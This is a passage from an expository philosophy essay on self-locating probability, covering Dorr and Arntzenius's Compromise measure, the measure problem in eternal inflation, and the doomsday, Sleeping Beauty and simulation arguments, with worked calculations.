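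A cleaner example is the Cliff, an infinite half-plane that ends to the north in a straight cliff edge. The houses and their inhabitants get smaller and more crowded towards the edge. The houses stand in lines parallel to the edge, at distances in metres that are powers of two (such as 1/2, 1, 2 or 4). Black houses are scattered at random along each line, with an average gap equal to the line's distance from the edge. A grey house stands halfway between each black house and the edge, and a white house stands halfway between each grey house and the edge.

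If you count from north to south, each column has one house of each colour, so the probability of being in a black house is 1/3. If you instead count along the line 4 metres from the edge, there is a black house every 4 metres on average. The grey houses on this line share columns with the black houses on the 8-metre line, and the white houses with those on the 16-metre line, so there is a grey house every 8 metres and a white house every 16. An average 16-metre stretch therefore has four black houses, two grey and one white, which gives a probability of 4/7. All the other lines give the same answer. You can't decide between 1/3 and 4/7 by counting within growing concentric circles, because the circles eventually cross the edge and contain infinitely many houses.

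Dorr and Arntzenius propose to split the difference. A cosmological measure μ assigns each property a share, between 0 and 1, of the observers in a world, even when there are infinitely many. Their principle, Compromise, is:

C(I am F | H) = w₁ × Exp(μ₁(F) | H) + w₂ × Exp(μ₂(F) | H) + …

Here μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the simple measures that are well defined if H is true. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1 and are generally larger for simpler measures. H must be a qualitative hypothesis specific enough to determine which measures are well defined. If The Cliff has only the two measures above and they are equally simple, your prior for being in a black house should be (1/3 + 4/7) ÷ 2 = 19/42, or about 45 per cent.

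Another option would be to let each person choose any simple measure. Dorr and Arntzenius find this too permissive, because simple measures can disagree as much as one likes. Suppose each column has 1,000 houses, of which only the southernmost is black, and houses become 1,000 times denser with each step towards the cliff. Counting by columns gives a probability of 0.001 for being in a black house, and counting along lines gives about 0.999. Someone who used only the first measure would treat being in a black house as overwhelming evidence against The Cliff, and someone who used only the second would treat not being in one the same way. Dorr and Arntzenius call such confidence unnecessarily dogmatic. If the two measures are given equal weight, the prior probability of being in a black house, given The Cliff, is about 1/2. Neither discovery could then reduce the odds of The Cliff by more than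 a factor of about two, compared with a theory that predicted the discovery with certainty.

People can still disagree about the weights, because Dorr and Arntzenius do not explain how to measure simplicity or convert it into numbers. They allow that other considerations may matter too. Some probably do, because every measure relies on a definition of "observer", and if only simplicity mattered, a definition that includes rocks might get substantial weight. They also leave open whether to keep Proportion. The best way of excluding such definitions might leave only measures that agree with Proportion in finite worlds, which would make Proportion a special case of the general theory. Otherwise, they say, Proportion might start to look like an ugly and ad hoc addition.

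### Eternal inflation and the measure problem

In cosmology, infinite populations arise from the successful theory of inflation, according to which the very early universe expanded exponentially. In typical models of how this happened, inflation is eternal. Pockets of ordinary space keep forming, but the inflating space around them grows too fast for them ever to fill it. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares the formation of these pockets to bubbles in boiling water and explains that the constants of nature may differ between them. Only a few kinds of pocket can support life, but there are infinitely many of those pockets, and each typically contains infinitely many observers.

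Limiting Proportion does not apply in relativistic space-time, because the closest equivalents of spheres there generally contain infinitely many observers. Physicists usually count observers inside some other finite region and then let that region grow. But the result depends sensitively on how one chooses the region, as Khoury and Wong explain in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022), and this difficulty is called the measure problem.

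Dorr and Arntzenius describe four of the many measures that physicists have proposed:

- The proper-time measure starts from a bounded region of space and follows freely moving clocks forward from it. It counts what happens before the clocks reach a given time, and then lets that time increase without limit.
- The scale-factor measure is similar, but it follows each path until the space around it has expanded by a given factor.
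- The causal-diamond measure follows a single path through space-time. It counts what lies both in the future of an early point on the path and in the past of a late point, and then moves the two points farther apart.
- The pocket-based measure finds the shares within each type of pocket separately and then combines them, using a further rule to weight the types.

*Anthropic Likelihood for the Cosmological Constant and the Primordial Density Perturbation Amplitude* (2011) roughly equates the pocket-based measure with counting observers in a volume that expands with space, and the scale-factor measure with counting them in a physical volume.

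The proper-time measure fails badly because new pockets form at an exponentially growing rate. Suppose the number of pockets grows tenfold in each unit of time. Whenever we stop counting, 90 per cent of the pockets are less than one unit old and 99 per cent are less than two units old. In inflationary models, the unit is a tiny fraction of a second. Observers who appear soon after their pocket forms therefore vastly outnumber those who appear as late as we did. Physicists call this the youngness paradox. We find that the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but on the proper-time measure almost everyone should find it hotter.

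On the proper-time measure, almost all observers are "Boltzmann babies", which form by chance while their surroundings are still far too hot for life and are soon killed by the heat. Even given everything we know about our past, the measure makes it highly probable that we are about to die the same way. At least some versions of the pocket-based measure have the opposite problem. If you follow a finite part of a pocket like ours into the future, you find only finitely many ordinary observers but an unlimited number of Boltzmann brains. Dorr and Arntzenius compare this with The Cliff, where the answer also depends on the direction in which you count.

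### Why a bad measure drops out

Under Compromise, a measure on which our evidence is extremely improbable has almost no effect on what we should believe now. Suppose a theory H has two simple measures. The first has a weight of 0.9 but gives our evidence E a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The second has a weight of 0.1 and gives E a probability of 1/1000. Then

C(E | H) = 0.9 × 10⁻³⁰ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

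Almost all of this comes from the second measure. After we update on E, the first measure's weight falls from 0.9 to about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. If the first measure implies that we are about to be roasted and the second implies that we are not, we can be almost certain that we are not.

Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that the existence of such a measure is no reason to reject the theory. That is slightly too strong on their own formula. If a rival theory had a single simple measure, and E had a probability of 1/1000 on it, E would favour the rival over H by a factor of ten, because 90 per cent of H's weight went to a measure on which E is vanishingly improbable. But this factor is small compared with the 10²⁷ that would apply if that measure were H's only one. Dorr and Arntzenius agree that we would have reason to reject a theory if our evidence were vanishingly improbable on every simple measure, but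 nobody has shown this for eternal inflation.

Some physicists draw a more drastic conclusion from the measure problem. In a 2011 article, Paul Steinhardt called the measure "an ad hoc addition" and asked what the point of inflationary theory was if it made no firm predictions. Max Tegmark, in his 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*, called the problem "the greatest crisis facing physics today" and took it as a sign that space and time are not infinite. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that we have no good reason to be confident that the universe is finite, or that it has a unique simple measure. They write that "firm predictions are overrated" if such predictions have to follow from uncontroversial principles that settle every prior.

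They add that cosmologists already work much in line with Compromise. When the proper-time measure failed, cosmologists looked for another simple measure rather than abandoning eternal inflation or suspecting that they were Boltzmann babies. But Steinhardt's complaint still has some force, because a theorist who can change the measure after every failure can protect a theory for a long time. Compromise discourages this by giving complicated measures less weight, but nobody can calculate the penalty until someone specifies the weights.

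### Is there a fact about which measure is right?

Tegmark wrote in 2005 that there is a correct measure that "nature subscribes to", and that physicists need to find out which one. Andrei Linde has similarly described the measure as part of the theory that physicists test. In Page's *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014), each complete theory comes with its own measure over all possible observations, which represents in some sense how much each occurs. On this picture, the facts about the world include which measure is right, as well as what fields and particles there are.

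Dorr and Arntzenius find additional facts about the right measure obscure and see no need for them. Someone who believes in such facts would presumably follow a rule much like the Principal Principle: given that μ is the right measure, your prior for being F should equal the expected value of μ(F). This raises the question of why anyone who accepts objective chances should object to a fact about the right measure.

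Their answer depends on what chances are. On a view that David Lewis developed, facts about chance consist entirely in facts about what happens in the world. The true chances are those assigned by the probability function that best combines simplicity with fit to actual events. If the right measure were defined in a similar way, as the simple measure that best fits the observer's own properties, an ordinary person and a Boltzmann brain in the same world could name different measures and both be correct. "Nature subscribes to μ" would then be a claim about the speaker's place in the world, but on Tegmark's picture it has to be a claim about the world itself.

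Other philosophers think that chances are basic facts that can't be reduced in this way, so they may be less troubled by another basic fact. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that even these philosophers need a reason to believe in it. Chance has a large role in science and everyday thought, but the idea of a measure that nature subscribes to is recent, and nobody has given much of an argument for it. Cosmologists also don't need it to make sense of their work. If you start with a reasonable prior that includes credences about which measure nature subscribes to, and delete those credences, you are left with a weighted average of simple measures, as in Compromise. Your credences about physics and your place in the world stay the same.

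### Attempts to solve the problem since 2017

Khoury and Wong try to derive a measure from indifference. They model eternal inflation as a random walk between types of vacuum, the states empty space can be in. The probability of ending up in a given type depends on which vacuum inflation began in and how much later our pocket formed. Khoury and Wong know neither, so they treat all starting vacua and all times as equally likely. The result matches the vacuum probabilities that Raphael Bousso had proposed as the first stage of the causal-diamond approach. It also implies that we live early in the process, long before Boltzmann brains become common.

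Khoury and Wong give all times equal weight. A uniform distribution over unlimited time is not a true probability distribution, so they have to impose a cut-off and later remove it. They argue that equal weights are appropriate because the equation for the random walk has the same form at every moment. But they grant that one could instead give later times more weight, because the volume of space keeps growing and the number of observers grows with it. That choice leads to the pocket-based measure. They then compare how well the two hypotheses predict our data and, under certain assumptions about how fast vacua decay, find that the evidence overwhelmingly favours equal weights.

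Adlam's objection applies to the first step, because she treats uncertainty about which universe in a multiverse is ours as purely self-locating, and nothing placed us at one time rather than another. The objection is less of a problem for Dorr and Arntzenius, who could include both measures in the average and use the evidence to decide between them.

The measure problem remains unsolved, as Janssen says in 2026, and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) still lists it among the difficulties that weaken inflation's predictive power. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) is more optimistic. It grants that the problem "has not been fully solved" but adds that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. Its model avoids the hardest part of the problem because every region ends up in the same vacuum.

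Nomura and Ugajin's *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity* (2026) takes probabilities directly from quantum mechanics, by conditioning on what observers have measured. Their approach doesn't weight anything by the total volume of space-time, so the youngness paradox doesn't arise. But they have to assume that Boltzmann brains never form in empty space with a positive vacuum energy. Otherwise, their theory would favour a universe that starts empty, in our current vacuum, over one that starts in a state leading to inflation, by a factor of about *e* to the power 10¹²⁰. Boltzmann brains in the empty universes would then vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

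Physicists also need to know how often each type of vacuum forms. Coudarchet, Freivogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Lorentzian Geometry of Tunneling in Global de Sitter at Late Time* that the standard account sometimes fails to describe a small bubble forming inside a space that has already grown very large. They model this process differently and find that the bubbles form at the same rate as on the standard account.

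## Doomsday, Sleeping Beauty and simulation arguments after the paper, 2021 to 2026

Arntzenius and Dorr cite a paper by Bostrom on the doomsday argument, but the penultimate version of their chapter does not discuss that argument, Sleeping Beauty or the simulation argument by name. The calculations here, which are not theirs, apply Proportion to the three cases and assume the Principal Principle, so the two outcomes of a fair coin toss have equal priors.

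### Doomsday in a populated universe

In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas supposes that humanity has an even chance of dying out early, after 100 billion people have lived, or late, after 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷). You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. If humans are the only observers and all live equally long, then under Proportion the prior probability of having this birth rank is 1/10¹¹ given early doom and 1/10¹⁷ given late doom. Learning your birth rank therefore multiplies the odds of early doom by a million.

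Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, traces such reasoning to a calculation that penalises models in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers. Under Proportion, the size of the penalty depends on everyone in the universe. If there are N other observers, none of them human, the odds of early doom are multiplied by

(N + 10¹⁷) ÷ (N + 10¹¹).

This factor is a million when N is 0, about 2 when N is 10¹⁷, and about 1.001 when N is 10²⁰. If the universe contains enough other observers, humanity's fate barely changes the total number, so your birth rank is almost equally improbable either way.

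However, this only helps someone who is nearly certain that the universe is crowded. Suppose you give N = 0 a prior of 10 per cent and N = 10²⁰ a prior of 90 per cent, whatever happens to humanity. Being the 70 billionth human is far more probable if humans are alone, so that case largely determines the factor, which is about 990,000. Even with a one-in-a-million prior for being alone, the factor is about 1,000. Dorr and Arntzenius themselves think it unreasonable to dismiss the hypothesis that life is very rare.

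The full shift also returns if the rival hypotheses concern every civilisation. Suppose either all civilisations end after 100 billion lives or all of them reach 100 quadrillion, and there are no other observers. One observer in 10¹¹ then has your birth rank on the first hypothesis and one in 10¹⁷ on the second, however many civilisations there are. But if there are many civilisations and a separate coin toss decides each one's fate, about half the observers with your birth rank live in short-lived ones, and your credence in early doom stays near 1/2. The argument therefore raises the probability of a danger that all civilisations share, such as a discovery that destroys whoever makes it, more than that of a local accident, such as an asteroid strike.

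Thomas points out that learning your exact birth rank should hardly change your mind in real life, because you already know that you live before any future catastrophe. But under Proportion, your credence in early doom should have been high all along, because your prior has to take account of old evidence too.

### Sleeping Beauty and the rest of her life

For Sleeping Beauty, let each waking last one unit of time, and let N be all the other observer-time in the world. Her evidence on waking then has a prior probability of 1/(N + 1) on heads and 2/(N + 2) on tails, and her credence in heads should be

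(N + 2) ÷ (3N + 4).

Under Proportion, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 if the wakings are the only observer-time in the world, and it falls quickly towards 1/3 as the amount of other observer-time grows. If each waking lasts a day and the only other observer-time is 10,000 ordinary days in Beauty's life, her credence should be 0.33336. So in any realistic version of the case, a person who follows Proportion is practically a thirder.

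Dogramaci and colleagues show what is odd about this with a small version of the case, in which the only added day is the Sunday before the experiment, so N is 1. Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes during the experiment is 3/7. On Sunday it is 3/5, although she knows that the coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet. They report that defenders of self-sampling sometimes reply that such departures from the chances become negligible when there are many observers. That is true for Beauty, because her coin affects only one day. The reply fails for doomsday if humans are the only observers, because the chance event then determines whether almost all observers ever live.

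### Applying the chances to located observers

Thomas avoids these results by changing when the Principal Principle applies. On his view, the known chances determine your credences when your evidence is fully self-locating, meaning that it fits at most one person at one time in each possible world. He takes the principle to describe how chances guide people in ordinary circumstances, who know a good deal about who they are and what time it is. So he thinks it should not apply only to someone with no idea of her place in the world.

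Someone who knows that she is the 70 billionth human is fully located, so her credence in early doom should be 1/2. Before she learned this, she should have favored late doom by a million to one. Thomas accepts this consequence because knowing nothing about one's own place is such an exotic position that surprising results about it should not worry us too much.

Thomas reaches 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty by applying the chances twice. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, there would be only one place she could be in each world, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must therefore have been equally probable when she woke. If she instead learned that it was either heads-and-Monday or tails-and-Tuesday, there would again be only one place she could be in each world. Her credence in heads should again be 1/2, so tails-and-Tuesday must have been as probable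 as heads-and-Monday. All three possibilities were equally probable, so each gets 1/3. Elga instead assumed that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely given tails, and Thomas thinks his own argument is less open to the usual objections to indifference.

Thomas uses his principle to derive a general rule he calls Proportionality. In many cases, this rule makes your credence that you are F, given that you are G, equal to the expected number of Gs that are F divided by the expected number of Gs. Proportion instead uses the expected share of Gs that are F.

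The Incubator, where heads produces 100 observers and tails produces one, shows the difference. The expected number of observers is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, and heads contributes 50 of these, so your credence in heads should be 50/50.5, or 100/101, before you learn which cell you are in. The expected number of observers in cell 1 is 1, and heads contributes half of that, so your credence should fall to 1/2 once you learn that you are in cell 1. Under Proportion, your credence in heads instead starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/101.

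Thomas admits that his rule has an unwelcome consequence in a very large universe, where distant duplicates of us may exist and we may never have enough evidence to locate ourselves fully. In his example, the 100 quadrillion people of the late-doom world consist of a million widely separated copies of the 100 billion people of the early-doom world. You can't learn from ordinary evidence which copy you are, so on his rule you should favour late doom by a million to one. He accepts this, and notes that you should still have a credence of 1/2 that an ordinary coin lands heads, as long as the expected number of your duplicates doesn't depend on the toss.

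Proportion handles this case better. One observer in 100 billion has your evidence in either world, so the odds stay even. Each rule agrees with the chances in one version of the doomsday case and gives odds that differ from them by a factor of a million in the other. The duplicates are also related to Dorr and Arntzenius's complaint about abundant life, which they make against any bias towards large populations, because easier evolution would mean more people with evidence exactly like ours.

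Dividing expected numbers may also give no answer when those numbers are infinite. Suppose the chance of a population of 2 is 1/2, the chance of a population of 4 is 1/4, and so on without end. Each possible population contributes 1 to the expected number, which is therefore infinite. Proportion still gives an answer, because shares never exceed 1.

Thomas is more tentative about rival scientific theories, which often have no known chances. He suggests that when we call two hypotheses equally likely, we usually assume that we know our place in the world. If so, the doomsday argument fails for these theories too. But if we mean that the hypotheses would be equally likely for someone with no information about her place, he grants that the argument seems to succeed. He thinks we have little grasp of what would be likely from that position.

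### Weighting universes by matching observers

In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026), the philosopher Feraz Azhar and the physicists Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo adopt a similar weighting for cosmology. They consider a theory that assigns probabilities to many possible universes, each finite and described in full detail. On their view, an observer should reason as if she had been picked at random from all the observers who share her "subjective state" in a long list of universes generated by the theory. Her subjective state is everything she currently believes about herself and her surroundings. Each universe therefore counts in proportion to its probability multiplied by the number of observers it contains in that state.

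They illustrate this with a theory that gives two possible universes probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The first contains one observer in your state, who is about to have a heart attack. The second contains two, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. In 300 universes drawn from the theory, you would expect 500 observers in your state, with 100 in universes of the first kind and 400 in universes of the second. Of these 500, 300 would have heart attacks, so your risk is 60 per cent. If you weighted the universes only by their own probabilities, it would be 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or about 67 per cent.

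Azhar and colleagues derive the weighting from two assumptions. The first is that if you knew which universe was real, you should think yourself equally likely to be any of the matching observers in it. The second is that if the matching observers in each universe were numbered and you learned your number, you should rule out universes with too few observers to include it and otherwise keep to the theory's probabilities. Suppose the theory gives equal probability to a universe with a million matching observers and a universe with one. If you learned that you were number 1, you should think the two universes equally probable. But you had a one-in-a-million chance of being number 1 in the larger universe and were certain to be number 1 in the smaller, so before you learned your number, you should have thought the larger universe a million times more probable.

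They compare this to Elga's argument for 1/3. A supporter of Proportion will disagree with the second assumption, since it amounts to saying that your credence in heads should be 1/2 after you learn you are in cell 1.

Azhar and colleagues also argue that treating yourself as typical maximises the expected fraction of observers who draw correct conclusions. In their example, many observers measure a quantity with a random error of about 1 per cent. Some take their results at face value, while others assume they are atypical and that their results tend to be 10 per cent too high. Observers in the first group have a 0.95 probability of estimating the quantity to within 2 per cent of the truth, compared with about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for those in the second.

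This is a good reason not to assume that you are special in some particular way. But the example assumes we know which universe is real, so it supports treating observers within a universe equally and doesn't settle how to compare universes of different sizes. Suppose one universe has a million matching observers, the other has one, and everybody bets on the larger. They are all right if it is real and all wrong otherwise, so the expected fraction of correct bets is 1/2, the same as if everybody bet on the smaller. Betting on the larger universe does better only if we count the expected number of people who are right.

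Azhar and colleagues apply the weighting only to the universes that a single theory allows. They reject any preference for theories with more observers, which they think leads to "patent absurdity". They therefore avoid the complaint about abundant life when the different rates of life belong to rival theories. But their approach makes your credences depend on how physicists divide up their hypotheses. Suppose one theory says that a chance event was equally likely to produce a universe with a million observers like you or a universe with one. On their view, you should favour the larger by a million to one. If two theories with equal priors each predict one of these universes for certain, you should treat them equally. A later theory could unite the two by explaining the difference as chance, and your credences would have to change even if you learned nothing new about the universe's population.

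### How likely is it that we are simulated?

Simulated observers raise the same question about population. Suppose one world contains a single unsimulated observer, and a second contains one unsimulated observer and 1,000 simulated ones. All the observers have exactly the same evidence, and the two worlds have equal priors. Under Proportion, the probability that you are in a simulation is 1/2 × 1,000/1,001, or about 0.4995, and adding more simulations could never raise it above 1/2. Weighting each world by its number of observers instead gives 1,000/1,002, or about 0.998.

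As before, the result under Proportion depends on who else exists. If each world also contains 1,000 unsimulated people whose evidence differs from yours, evidence like yours is rare in the first world and common in the second, so the probability rises to about 0.997. If the simulators also copy these people 1,000 times, evidence like yours is equally common in both worlds and the probability returns to 0.4995.

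One common version of the simulation argument starts from the premise that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, objects that we have little evidence for this, because if we are in a simulation, we can infer little from our observations about how many people live outside it or how many simulations they run. He uses the weaker premise that the *expected* ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high, given that I am not in a simulation. He counts only people who live on something close to 21st-century Earth. Bostrom estimated that a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. Even a small chance that our descendants will run many such simulations could therefore make the expected ratio high.

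Suppose that, given that you are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that there are no simulated people and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 10. Thomas reasons that being unsimulated in a world without simulations is nine times as likely as being unsimulated in a world with them. Being simulated in a world with simulations is 100 times as likely as being unsimulated in such a world. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1. He proves that, if this is all your relevant evidence, the odds are always at least as high as the expected ratio.

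Proportion is consistent with the proof but makes the premise harder to satisfy. If there is one unsimulated observer and there may also be 1,000 simulated ones, learning that you were unsimulated would reduce your credence in the world with simulations from 1/2 to about 1/1,000, and the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated observers would be about 1. Under the rule in Thomas's earlier paper, that credence would be 1/2 once you learned this, and the expected ratio would be 500. So whether forecasts about computing power make it likely that we are simulated depends partly on whether being among the few unsimulated observers is evidence against a world with many simulations.

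Thomas also assumes that your credences should match the frequencies in a group if all you know is that you belong to it. He considers this relatively uncontroversial, but Adlam concludes in *Against Self-Location* that her objections to such principles may undermine some reasoning about simulations.

Another difficulty is that we may have evidence that we are not simulated. We ordinarily take ourselves to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, but a simulator could save effort by making a small world that only looks vast. If we compare ourselves only with people in worlds that really are vast, few of them will be simulated. If we instead include everyone whose world looks vast, we seem to ignore our relevant knowledge that our world really is vast. Thomas tentatively replies that if how things appear to us makes it likely that we are simulated, we may not be able to know that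 the universe is as large as it looks.

He rejects the common view that discovering simulations in our own world must make it more likely that we are in one. Suppose that people at the ground level run 100 simulated worlds, and each of these contains 100 more, which contain none. Only 101 of the 10,101 worlds contain simulations, and one of these is the ground level. Finding simulations could therefore be strong evidence that we live at the ground level.

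### Favouring observers who are not deceived

Another response is the discount for deceived observers, which Dogramaci and colleagues explore without endorsing. One motive for it comes from a case in which we start to develop technology for keeping people's brains in vats and feeding them false experiences. If everyone in a world gets an equal share, and you are confident that you are not deceived, you must also be confident that most other people are not deceived. You would then have reason to expect the technology to fail, or humanity to die out first, however well the research was going.

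A moderate discount makes little difference to the simulation case. If each of the 1,000 simulated observers counts for a tenth as much as an unsimulated one, weighting by number still makes the probability that you are simulated 100/102, or about 0.98. For even odds, each would have to count for only 1/500 as much, and with more simulations the fraction would have to be smaller still. It is also unclear whether simulated people are deceived. Thomas discusses a view, defended by David Chalmers, that people in a rich enough simulation are right about most everyday things, such as having eyes.

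The discount also conflicts with the chances. In the coin case that Dogramaci and colleagues describe, where Tuesday's observer is deceived only on heads, Monday's observer can have a credence of 1/2 in heads only if Monday gets the same prior on heads as on tails. If each of these priors is 1 unit and the discount factor is 0.1, Tuesday gets 0.1 on heads and 1 on tails, so the total prior for heads is 1.1/3.1, or about 0.35, even though the coin is fair.

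They can restore the prior for heads to 1/2 by assigning 9/40 to the possibility that the coin lands heads and you don't exist. Monday's observer still has a credence of 1/2 in heads, but someone who knows only that she exists in one of these worlds should still have a credence in heads of about 0.35.

It is also hard to say who counts as deceived. If you press a button that you know will shine red light on a white wall, the wall will look red. If that counts as being deceived, a large enough discount could make you confident that the wall is red. Dogramaci and colleagues consider defining deception by how inaccurate a person's rational credences are, but this is circular, because the discount is supposed to help determine which credences are rational.

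In a related case, your eyes are closed and you know that the wall in front of you will look red when you open them, but there is a small chance that trick lighting will be the cause. If the discount applies only to observers who are currently being fooled, opening your eyes lowers your credence in trick lighting, even though you see what you expected. With a discount factor of 0.1, that credence falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. You could therefore become more confident that the lighting is normal just by choosing to look.

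Discounting a person's whole life if she is ever deceived would prevent this, but it creates another conflict with the chances. Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed and the same evidence. A fair coin toss will determine whether both die at once or both live. If they die, nobody is ever deceived, so both get full weight. If they live, Harry will hallucinate a red room and Sally will really see one, so Harry gets only a tenth of full weight, even before he hallucinates. With priors of 1/2 for the two outcomes, and weighting by number, each of them should be about 65 per cent confident that they are about to die.
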